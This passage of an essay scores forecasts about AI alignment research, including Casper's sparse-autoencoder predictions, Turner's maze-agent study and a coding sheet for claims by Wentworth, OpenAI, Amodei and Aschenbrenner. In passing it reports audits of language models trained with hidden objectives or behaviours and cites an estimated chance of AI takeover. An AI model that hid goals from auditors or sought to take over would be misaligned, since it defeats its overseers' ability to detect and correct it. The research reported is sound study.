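| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 5. Using an SAE to remove abilities that the model did not show in the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
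| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in that data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 8. Using an SAE to spot anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 9. Adversarial training that perturbs SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 10. Arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the features | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
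| Total | 3.74 expected | 3 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

Casper expected the first three items because earlier interpretability papers had already done similar things. He thought achieving them would not show that SAEs can compete with other methods on practical tasks, and he gave each of the seven harder items at most a 25% chance.

### A good forecast of a disappointing paper

Casper scored the paper by giving it 1 − p points for each item it contained and −p points for each item it didn't, where p was the probability he had given that item. The total is the number of items the paper contained minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper fell short of his expectations.

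His mean Brier score was about 0.022 (0.2226/10), far better than the 0.21 that a constant forecast of 30%, the share of items that happened, would have scored. The −0.74 is compatible with this result because it measures how much the paper contained, not how accurate his probabilities were.

The shortfall was also unsurprising given his own probabilities. Those for the seven harder items add up to exactly 1, so on average he expected one of them to happen. But if the items were independent, there was a 33% chance that none would, and the most likely outcome, at about 25%, was the one that occurred: the first three items happened and no others did. Even a forecaster with perfect probabilities would often see a paper score −0.74.

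His Brier score was partly luck as well. If all ten probabilities had been exactly right, his expected score would have been about 0.10. Ten items are too few to tell whether he was lucky or too cautious, especially when a single decision by the research team, such as not comparing SAEs with other methods, settles several of them.

The paper's score also depends on how optimistic the forecaster is. A forecaster who agreed with Casper on the first three items but gave each of the others a 1% probability would have expected 2.81 items, so the same paper would have scored +0.19. That forecaster would also have had a better Brier score, about 0.004. A positive score may therefore mean only that the forecaster expected very little.

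### One word in item 6

Casper's grade for item 6 depends on a condition missing from the item's headline. The headline covered only finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data. In a note below it, he added that this would have to be competitive with screening the data to be useful, and that he doubted it would be. When he graded the item, he described it as "*competitively*" finding and removing such a behaviour, and said the paper definitely hadn't done that.

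A lenient grader who read only the headline might have counted the paper's experiments with adjusting features. The paper's score would then be 4 − 3.74 = +0.26, and Casper's Brier score would be (0.2226 − 0.0625 + 0.5625)/10, or about 0.072. He would still look like a good forecaster, but the paper would have beaten his expectations. A strict grader who rejected both item 3 and item 6 would give the paper a score of −1.74 and Casper a Brier score of about 0.082.

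Even the item Casper put at 99% leaves some room for doubt. He had predicted experiments in which people look at the text that activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed many such examples in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper he was grading, but for their measurements they had another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations per feature and checked only some by hand. Nobody seems to have disputed the item.

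In October 2024, Casper published eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and wrote a comparison with other methods into each one. He gave the new version of item 6 a 60% probability, up from 25%, even though it now explicitly required competing with fine-tuning and unlearning methods.

A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion. If the team got a good result on any one of the eight items, it would probably write a paper about that result alone, and its next paper might be about something else. Casper's probabilities added up to 1.65 items per paper, which the team member thought was much too high, advising him to predict what would happen by a given date instead. Casper replied that 1.65 didn't seem crazy to him but promised not to complain much if the next paper did a single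 thing really well.

### Agreeing on the grades but not on their meaning

Casper drew a much broader conclusion from the May paper than his ten predictions could support. He began to suspect that "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work to improve one's reputation, explained Anthropic's approach to interpretability better than the aim of practical safety did. Commenters on *EIS XIII* mostly accepted his grades and argued about this suspicion.

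One commenter fairly objected that the criticism was too strong, because it matters whether the method works on large models, and independent researchers can't test this. Templeton and colleagues had previously used SAEs on a tiny one-layer model, and wrote that the major concern at the time was whether the method would scale. They then trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using. None of Casper's ten items asked about scale, so they got no credit for answering their main question. Another commenter defended Casper by comparing the paper to a profitable company whose share price falls because investors had hoped for more.

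A third asked whether steering the model by turning features up or down wasn't already a practical task. Casper answered that this was why he had counted item 3, but said the researchers had chosen edits that suited their features and had not compared the results with other ways of changing a model. He suggested starting from a list of edits fixed in advance. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

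Some commenters shared his doubts for more specific reasons. One asked whether turning down the sycophancy features would change a model's score on a sycophancy benchmark. The same commenter found that some text closely related to dangerous AI only weakly activated the feature for it, which would make the feature hard to use as an alarm. Anthropic later made the effects of steering easier to measure. It steered a model using features for social bias and political ideology from the same set, and tested the steered model on two standard knowledge benchmarks.

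The commenters also disputed Casper's claim that Anthropic's publicity had misled people, a question that grading the ten items could not have settled. The investment firm a16z had told governments that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The commenters blamed a16z, since Anthropic's researchers had openly said that many challenges remained. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought that broad claims about interpretable features had contributed to the misconception.

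The commenter who stressed scale said that Casper's view would become more convincing if Anthropic didn't make "significant progress" within a year on evaluating how robust the approach was. That forecast has a deadline, but "significant progress" is the kind of vague wording Casper had tried to avoid.

Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* did have a threshold. It asked whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items on his list by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Three had already happened, so five of the seven harder ones were needed. The market stood at 16% at one point. After the deadline, its creator presumed that the answer was no and gave people a few days to argue otherwise. The market resolved NO on 2 June 2025.

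This result is less informative than it seems, because it would be correct whether researchers had achieved none of the seven harder items or four of them, and four would have been considerable progress. The creator also didn't grade the items one by one. Eighteen people had traded, and anyone who had bet on yes had a reason to speak up, but that is weaker evidence than a search of the literature. A separate market for each of the seven harder items would have been more informative.

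### Forecasting a mouse in a maze

Alex Turner's team had asked other people for forecasts a year earlier. The team studied a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was somewhere else. They were interested in shard theory, the idea that a trained agent can have several goals that different situations activate, instead of one overall objective.

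In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to put probabilities on a long list of statements before he published the results. Members of the team had recorded their own predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias and to notice when something surprised them. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Without that promise, readers could have guessed that the methods had worked, since researchers are less likely to share failures.

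The answers show how much the wording of an item matters. One item was that a simple probe, about halfway through the network, would locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Readers who answered gave this a probability between 60% and 80%. Another item was that the network has a single objective that it plans over "in some reasonable sense", and the answers ranged from 0.5% to 80%. Some of that gap may be real disagreement about the network. But one reader declined to give a probability for the rival statement, that the agent has several goals, and wrote that it depended on the definition.

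Some statements began with "We will conclude that", for example that retraining the network is "more promising" than editing it. One reader asked what either phrase meant, and another wrote "conclude what you want" in place of a probability. The team's opinion determines the outcome of such an item, so a forecaster who knew the team well could get it right while knowing little about the network.

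One commenter advised the team to write down what they would expect if a particular assumption held and if it didn't. Someone who has recorded only a failed prediction can explain the failure away and keep whichever assumptions they prefer.

### Which of two ideas will do better?

Asking which of two methods will get the better result also makes a forecast gradable. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset of such questions. Each one gives a research goal, the benchmarks that measure it and two competing ideas. For example, the forecaster might read about two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to break its rules) and predict which will succeed more often.

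Standard AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even when they could look up related papers. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The researchers built a dedicated system for the task and also tested it on unpublished projects, whose results no model could have read during training.

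*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach on a larger scale. The researchers collected public leaderboards, used the linked papers to describe each idea, and trained models to predict which idea in a comparison would win. They note that people routinely form useful hunches about such comparisons from earlier work, although the outcomes are very hard to predict.

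A prediction that one method will beat another is easy to grade because it needs no threshold for success, but it doesn't address whether the winner is any good. If one method catches 20% of a model's lies and another catches 25%, the second wins, but neither would make a dangerous model safe. Leaderboards also favour work with a clear metric, and they presumably contain few of the ideas researchers tried and abandoned. A model trained on leaderboards could become very good at picking benchmark winners without learning much about which research agendas will matter.

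### From a sharp test back to the loose claim

The main objection to all these predictions is that a precise test of one paper, or one network, may be weak evidence about whether a research agenda will matter. Someone who said in May 2024 that SAEs would be crucial for AI safety could accept all of Casper's grades without changing their mind, because the contents of one paper depend on what one team wanted to study that spring.

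Choosing a test can also replace the claim with a different one. Most of Casper's harder items asked whether SAEs could do a known job better than existing tools. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody was looking for. This was part of their appeal from the start. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Templeton and colleagues saw SAEs as having an advantage over simple probes because they could train an SAE once and then look for anything, including the unexpected. If SAEs turn out to matter for that reason, it will matter little whether they also beat a standard fine-tuning method.

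A test can also be weaker than the claim it is meant to check. In 2024 Neel Nanda set up a market on whether SAEs would beat other methods at some practical task within a year. It stood at 63% that October, and Casper thought that was too low. The market would resolve yes if SAEs won at a single task, even if simpler methods won at every other one.

Even a test only loosely tied to the claim can shift people's confidence a little. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of success if SAEs will eventually matter and a 20% chance if they won't. Failure is then 70% likely if they will matter and 80% likely if they won't, so one failure lowers a 50% belief in SAEs to only about 47%. Five independent failures would lower it to 34%. Several weak tests can therefore provide useful evidence about a loose claim, provided that they don't all measure the same thing.

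Researchers have run several such tests since Casper made his predictions. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* (2025), Subhash and Josh wanted to provide "a single rigorous data point". They used SAEs to help detect concepts in a model's activity under the difficult conditions listed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. The SAEs did not consistently beat simpler methods. Another large evaluation found the same for steering, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

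A later test used an artificial model with about 16,000 known features, so the right answers were known. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports an F1 score of 0.88 for the best SAE and 0.97 for a simple probe, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because they have to find a concept without the labelled examples that a probe learns from.

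SAEs did better when researchers had to find something they didn't already know about. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues that Carlsmith cites, three of the four teams found the model's hidden goal, using techniques that included SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. But one of the researchers behind the experiment later pointed out that ordinary semantic search had also worked well, and that deleting gendered words worked well on a bias-removal task that people had considered a success for SAEs. A method can therefore pass a test and later look much less impressive, when somebody tries an easier way.

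In a larger set of audits, researchers used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. The AI agents investigating them did best with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest models, but those that helped often made results worse on models with more robust training.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that SAEs will outperform simpler tools at known tasks. *The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability, similarly says that attempts to use feature maps for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. The results are much weaker evidence about discovery, which only the audits tested. Anthropic's team has not given up on SAEs, and a contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) says they "have become a valuable tool".

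These tests are even weaker evidence against "interpretability will be crucial", because in several of them the simpler method that did as well or better was a probe, which is also an interpretability tool. The results count against the prediction if it meant SAEs, but give it some support if it meant probes.

*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* also says that some future form of SAE might be useful even if current ones aren't, and that people with a promising idea could reasonably keep working on it. That is a sensible reason to continue some research, but the forecast has no deadline, and no test of a current SAE can refute it.

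It would help if supporters of an agenda followed the advice Turner's team received and stated, before a test, how likely the test is to succeed if the agenda will matter and how likely if it won't. In a later discussion of the maze experiment, someone offered to bet on how a newer kind of agent would behave in the same maze, and asked why the expected result wouldn't be a problem for shard theory. One reply gave even odds that the agent would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time. Another said that shard theory for language models would not gain or lose much either way. If so, the result has nearly the same probability whether or not the theory is true, and a useful bet about shard theory would need a different experiment.

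## Coding five alignment claims step by step

Casper and Turner's team worded their predictions so that other people could grade them. Most people who make claims about alignment agendas don't, so a coder has to put their claims into a form that can be graded. The coder can borrow methods for this from the studies of intelligence reports and futurists.

Five of the statements quoted earlier make a reasonable test. They are Wentworth's forecast that alignment research would gain a paradigm within about five years, OpenAI's four-year goal, Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability, the forum draft's claim that transparency research "will be crucial", and the claim in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay that present techniques will fail for superhuman systems. Aschenbrenner later joined OpenAI's superalignment team.

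### The coding sheet

For each claim, the coder fills in nine entries:

- Speaker and date.
- Goal or forecast. A goal gets no probability, however confident the team sounds. If the speaker also made a forecast about reaching the goal, that forecast gets its own sheet.
- Event, in the original words.
- Deadline, and whether the speaker stated it or the coder supplied it.
- Condition, including any that the speaker added elsewhere before the outcome was known.
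- Hedge, meaning every word that weakens the claim.
- Inferred probability, as a range.
- A lenient and a strict success criterion. The lenient one is the least that would fit the words, and the strict one is what a sceptic could fairly demand.
- Outcome on each criterion, or "not yet due", or "uncodable".

A claim is uncodable here if its hedge says only that something is possible, because the coder would then have to invent the probability.

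The coder should write both criteria before looking at the evidence. That is no longer fully possible for these five claims, because anyone who follows the field knows roughly how some of them are turning out. The next best option is to take the criteria, where possible, from what the speakers wrote or said around the time of the claim.

The table shows the result as of October 2026. The probabilities are illustrative and did not come from a panel of readers. A proper study would survey several people and publish the spread of their answers.

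| Entry | Wentworth | OpenAI | Amodei | Forum draft | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2021 | July 2023 | April 2025 | Early 2020s | 2023 |
| Type | Forecast | Goal | Goal | Forecast | Forecast |
| Event | Alignment work "will undergo a phase transition" to a "basically-paradigmatic state" | "Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" | Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" | Today's transparency research "will be crucial" to later schemes | Techniques "predictably fail to work for superhuman systems" |
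| Deadline | End of 2026 (stated as "~5 years") | July 2027 (stated) | End of 2027 (stated, but ambiguous) | None | None |
| Condition | None | AI is capable enough to do alignment research | None | Someone finds a much better scheme | Superhuman systems exist |
| Hedge | "~", "basically" | "Not guaranteed", "optimistic" | None | "Not crazy to imagine" | "Probably" |
| Illustrative probability | 0.65–0.95 | None, as it is a goal | None, as it is a goal | Uncodable | 0.75–0.95 |
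| Lenient criterion | Several organisations share a general plan and a set of tools | Developers align an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best people | Interpretability tools find most planted flaws in a blind test | A later scheme uses a tool that grew out of today's research | Human raters can't tell whether a superhuman system's plan is legal |
| Strict criterion | Rival camps agree on the basic questions and tools | Most machine-learning and safety researchers accept that the problem is solved | The tools find most problems in a new model before other tests do | The scheme fails without the tool, and nothing could replace it | A superhuman system trained with RLHF doesn't do what its developers intend |
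| Outcome | Lenient arguably met, strict not met so far, due in under three months | Not yet due | Not yet due | Uncodable | Not yet due |

### A paradigm by the end of 2026

Wentworth gave his whole plan a better than even chance of working, and he called the paradigm shift a "crucial load-bearing part" of the reasoning behind his optimism. If the plan can't work in time without the shift, the shift must be at least as probable as the plan. Suppose he thought the plan had a two-thirds chance once the shift had happened. The shift would then need a probability above 0.5 ÷ ⅔ = 0.75 for the plan's chance to exceed 50%. His "will" sounds even more confident. Using the plan's probability for the paradigm forecast would therefore likely understate his confidence in the shift. The range of 0.65 to 0.95 is centered on 0.8, and its lower end allows for the plan succeeding without the shift.

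The deadline in the table follows the countdown in Wentworth's 2022 update and ignores the few months of leeway in "~5 years".

The criterion is harder to choose. Arb Research's 2025 *Shallow Review* estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", in which developers repeatedly adjust a model by optimizing its outputs. Its estimate for *Natural abstractions*, the entry that covers Wentworth's own approach, is 1 to 10. Most of the people counted therefore share a general method and a set of tools, though not his. Wentworth had written that there was "more than one possible future paradigm", so a lenient grader could say that the field has found one.

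He would almost certainly object. In *The Plan* he argued that improving an AI system on stand-in measures of alignment won't bring anyone much closer to alignment, just as improving the range of gliders won't get anyone to the moon. He also said that alignment researchers didn't know which questions mattered most, which approximations worked, what they could safely ignore or how to divide the problem up, whereas engineers who launch satellites know all of this. Arb Research's summary of the reasoning behind iterative alignment partly supports him, because it consists largely of assumptions, for example that AI systems will find it hard to deceive people without practice.

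The strict criterion is therefore agreement among rival camps. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought a paradigm gains its status by solving problems that practitioners already regard as acute. A survey could test for agreement by asking researchers from several camps whether any one approach has solved a problem they all considered important.

Wentworth himself has become more pessimistic. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* he thought the shape of the paradigm had become visible, partly because he and two other theorists had converged on roughly the same problem. He also thought the paradigm was forming somewhat faster than he had expected. At the end of 2024 he wrote that he had "largely given up on that hope" and that his probability of a good outcome was now below 50%. A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he described the search for his next major result as "wide open, very exploratory".

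An author's verdict shouldn't decide the outcome, because authors can be too harsh or too generous with themselves, but it is good evidence of what the author meant. AI companies were already doing a lot of iterative alignment in 2024, and Wentworth evidently didn't count it as the paradigm he had predicted. This favours the strict criterion. The 2025 update still refers to a "future theory", which counts against his fallback forecast that he would at least have a workable paradigm of his own.

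A forecast with a deadline can come true at any time before the deadline, but it can fail only once the deadline passes. A lenient grader could mark Wentworth's forecast correct today, while a strict one has to wait until January 2027 to mark it wrong. Anyone who adds up results before the deadlines pass will therefore count too many successes.

### OpenAI's goal after the team had gone

In May 2024, about ten months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, the team's two leaders resigned within days of each other. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. It also reported that the company had never fulfilled its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to superalignment. Arb Research's 2025 review found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI.

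The table codes this claim as "not yet due" because the deadline is July 2027. The end of the team makes success less likely, and a coder should record it as evidence. It does not justify entering "failed", because the goal belonged to the company, which had said that it expected many teams to contribute.

Leike had also given Filan intermediate dates. After two years, he wanted a good sense of which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, and after three he wanted that system to be mostly finished. Those dates, mid-2025 and mid-2026, have passed, and the team that would have reported on them no longer exists.

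The condition in the table comes from the same interview. Leike said that if AI models weren't yet good enough to do useful alignment research, the project might take longer "but for the best reasons", because the problem would be less urgent. The condition is reasonable, but OpenAI's announcement didn't mention it, and a lenient coder could use it to excuse almost any delay. To prevent that, the coder should decide before July 2027 what counts as "good enough". Leike also said that if the team missed its goal despite having capable models, "we have to tell the public". That promise is easier to grade than the goal, although Leike has since left OpenAI.

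The lenient criterion also has a weakness. A few weeks after the announcement, Leike told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the team really wanted to be able to align a system about as smart as the smartest human alignment researchers, a much narrower target than superintelligence. But he had told Filan that such a system was only a step towards the four-year goal. The strict criterion, which comes from OpenAI's footnote, is closer to what the company announced.

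Leike's interview with Wiblin also contains a forecast that needs a separate sheet. He thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work", which a coder might enter as 0.6 to 0.85. Applying that range to the four-year deadline would be a mistake. When Wiblin suggested that four years was a best-case scenario, Leike answered only that "a lot of things can be done in four years." He may have thought that the approach would probably work eventually but that finishing by 2027 was unlikely.

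OpenAI was optimistic about what "a focused, concerted effort" could achieve. If OpenAI abandoned that effort in 2024, the condition failed, and a coder should mark the forecast as void. Critics could fairly object that this lets a company escape a bad grade by breaking its own promise. The grade should depend on what the forecast was about. A company that predicts its own success should lose points if it abandons the effort, but a researcher who predicts that a method will work shouldn't be marked down because an employer stopped funding it.

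The two leaders' later statements don't settle much. When he left, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, while Sutskever was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, as Fortune (2024) reported. Taken literally, "confident" might mean 90%, but people tend to be polite in farewell messages. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, has since argued that alignment is not solved but looks increasingly solvable. He thinks developers align existing models fairly well and could hand the harder problem to AI systems slightly below superintelligence, which is close to the plan he had at OpenAI. If that plan succeeds at Anthropic by July 2027, his forecast about the method will look accurate, but OpenAI will not have reached its goal.

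### Detecting most model problems by 2027

In the table, "by 2027" means by the end of 2027, because a coder choosing between two possible deadlines should avoid recording a failure that the speaker could reasonably dispute.

The most recent evidence in favour is Anthropic's June 2026 collection of informal research notes, which describes how its researchers use SAEs. They typically start with transcripts in which a model behaved in a concerning way and look for the features that were active at the time. They can then use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts. The first step doesn't count towards the strict criterion because someone had already noticed the bad behaviour, but the monitoring could count if it caught problems that nobody had found by other means.

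The notes also describe the work as "unwieldy". Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme tried to make this easier by training an SAE on the average activity over a whole message. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE mostly showed features for digits and arithmetic, while the new one showed a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

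A judge model preferred the new features in 77% of comparisons of how completely they described a message. But the new features were less useful for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary features. These results concern how easily people can read the features of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Amodei's goal is about the share of a leading model's problems that the tools detect, which neither figure measures.

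A coder might assign a probability of 0.75 to 0.95 to Amodei's separate bet that interpretability will become reliable within 5 to 10 years, using one sheet for April 2030 and another for April 2035.

### "Crucial" and "not crazy"

The forum draft gives no deadline for finding a better alignment scheme, so a coder would have to guess one. The phrase "not crazy to imagine" rules out little besides a probability near zero, so one reader might infer 10% and another 50%.

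A coder could drop the hedge and enter "will be crucial" as 0.9, which would be precise but unfair to the writer. The coder could instead enter 0.5, the value used for "might" in the Canadian study, but the score would then be 0.25 whether or not transparency research turns out to be crucial.

Anthropic's use of SAEs shows that transparency tools help with today's models, but the draft's claim was about a future scheme that would solve problems today's techniques can't. Even if such a scheme appeared and used SAEs, the strict criterion would require someone to show that it would fail without them and that no other tool could replace them. The lenient criterion is too easy to meet, because almost any later scheme could use some tool that descends from current research.

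### Present techniques and superhuman systems

The table applies Aschenbrenner's claim to plain RLHF alone. He thought that RLHF would "probably predictably" fail to scale, but he wrote of scalable oversight that "it might work!" and called it the closest thing to a plausible plan. Applying his claim to every technique in use in 2023 would make his forecast bolder than it was. The range in the table comes from reading "probably" as about 0.75 and "predictably" as at least 0.9.

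The lenient criterion uses his own example, in which a future model that is superhuman at many tasks proposes a complicated business plan and its owner wants to know whether the plan breaks the law. If human raters can't tell, they can't reliably train the model to obey the law. An experiment could test this fairly soon in a narrow field where AI systems already outperform most experts. People could dispute whether such a system counts as "superhuman", so the table lists the condition as not yet met.

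The strict criterion may never be tested, because developers who believe the forecast will add other methods before they build a superhuman system. Nobody will then learn what RLHF would have done on its own. Intelligence analysts raised the same objection about warnings that lead policy makers to prevent the predicted event.

Coding these claims separately also risks counting one opinion twice. OpenAI lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor to its July 2023 announcement, which makes nearly the same claim about current techniques as he does. If both statements turn out to be right, that is closer to one correct prediction than to two.

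Someone can expect plain RLHF to fail and still think that developers will probably avoid disaster by other means. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about AI risk overall and considered alignment solvable. Buck (2023), in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, estimated a related risk. If AI companies follow roughly the plan he described and deploy transformative AI within ten years, he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that this leads to an AI takeover.

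This forecast fits the coding sheet much better because it has a condition, a period and a probability range. At the midpoint of 0.15, it would score 0.0225 if there were no takeover and 0.7225 if there were. It is still vague about what counts as following the plan.

### How much the criterion matters

Two graders may agree on every fact about the field and still give Wentworth's forecast very different scores because they use different criteria. At an inferred probability of 0.8, a grader who uses the lenient criterion and finds it met gives a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A grader who uses the strict criterion and finds it unmet gives (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The first score is excellent, and the second is far worse than the 0.25 that a person gets by always answering 50%.

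For a forecast f, the gap between the two scores is

f² − (1 − f)² = 2f − 1

so it grows with the forecaster's confidence. It is 0.3 at the lower end of Wentworth's range (0.65), 0.6 in the middle and 0.9 at the upper end (0.95). At 0.5 it is zero.

This gives forecasters an incentive to hedge. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 without defining the event, and the grader has a chance w of being lenient and marking the forecast correct, and otherwise marks it wrong. The expected score is 0.04w + 0.64(1 − w) = 0.64 − 0.6w, which beats the 0.25 for "might" only if w is above 0.65. The forecaster can avoid this risk by defining the event or by hedging, but only a definition gives readers any information.

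Publishing both scores is better than averaging them because it shows readers that the dispute is about the meaning of "paradigmatic". Averaging would give Wentworth 0.34, which is wrong on both readings.

### Harder than geopolitics

Outcome raters in the intelligence studies could judge an event without knowing who had predicted it. This is difficult in alignment because the field is small. In 2023 Aschenbrenner considered 300 full-time technical researchers a plausible estimate, and the natural abstractions agenda has at most ten. Removing Wentworth's name wouldn't help much, since anyone qualified to judge a claim about "natural latents" knows the idea is his. Many of those people are also his colleagues or compete with him for funding.

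Raters from neighbouring fields could judge the narrower facts, such as whether a developer's report states that an interpretability tool found a flaw first. They are less suited to judging whether the field has a paradigm. Raters would need a survey to judge OpenAI's strict criterion, because it depends on what researchers believe.

The evidence is also more one-sided than in geopolitics. Many news organisations report on an election, but most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's interpretability tools comes from Anthropic. The *Shallow Review* is more independent, but its writers use only public information, spent about two hours on each entry and say that they aren't specialists in most of the subjects.

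Very few claims have reached their deadlines. None of the five has a final outcome on its strict criterion, and only Wentworth's forecast will get a Brier score in the next few months. One score is almost no evidence about a person's judgement, let alone about a research agenda.

Agendas also change their names and aims while a coder waits for a prediction to resolve. Leike told Filan that OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two parts. "Practical alignment", which worked on the company's current models, spread across many other teams, and "scalable alignment" became the superalignment team. OpenAI later dissolved that team. A coder who searched only for "superalignment" would miss the earlier work and whatever the team's 25 people did next.

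Searching for similar names can be just as misleading. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded its seven-person "mission alignment" team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created that team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is a different task from aligning superintelligence. A person or program that confused it with the superalignment team would date the end of the superalignment effort almost two years too late. Coders should therefore track the event in the original claim and keep a dated list of the teams involved.

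### The share that nobody can code

Of the five statements, two are goals, one is uncodable, and two are forecasts with a probability. Only one of those forecasts has a deadline. If someone ranked the speakers by Brier score in January 2027, only Wentworth would have a score, which would be about 0.64 under the strict criterion. Yet he was the only one of the three forecasters to give a date, and he publicly reported that his hopes had faded. A ranking based only on codable claims would put him at a disadvantage for this compared with people who were vaguer.

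The same thing can happen with larger numbers. Suppose supporters of agenda A make ten claims. Eight are uncodable, and the other two are forecasts with a probability of 0.8, both of which come true. Supporters of agenda B make ten codable forecasts, also at 0.8, and eight come true.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncodable claims | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Brier score, codable claims only | 0.04 | 0.16 |
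| Brier score with uncodable claims at 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

If we score only the codable claims, A looks four times better than B. But B's supporters were perfectly calibrated and told their readers much more. Entering the uncodable claims at 0.5 reverses the order, although that rule is crude, as the Canadian study showed. The share of uncodable claims is more informative here than either score, because a funder can see from it that A's excellent result rests on two forecasts.

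Clear and vague claims also tend to be about different subjects. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks forecasts about AI capabilities that Aschenbrenner made in June 2024. One was that a test of graduate-level science questions, on which the best model he cited scored 60%, would be beaten within "the next generation or two" of models. That forecast is fairly easy to grade because it has a measure and a rough deadline. His claim about alignment techniques has neither. A good record on benchmark forecasts is some evidence of judgement, but it doesn't show that he is right about RLHF.

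Even in that check, one of the successes depends on a generous reading. Aschenbrenner asked "what if" a model could spend millions of tokens (word fragments) thinking about a hard problem, and wrote that unlocking this ability would make models hugely more capable. Dubach credits him with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist. A strict coder would record only a conditional forecast of how much models would improve, not a prediction of whether or when they would gain the ability.

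The choice of agendas can introduce the same bias before anyone codes a claim. Arb Research says it tries to include early and hard-to-explain work but mostly ends up covering "legible work on legible problems". Claims drawn from such a review will include too few from theoretical agendas, where the uncodable share is probably highest. To avoid this, a coder could take a fixed number of claims from each agenda and report how many were goals, uncodable, not yet due, or scored.
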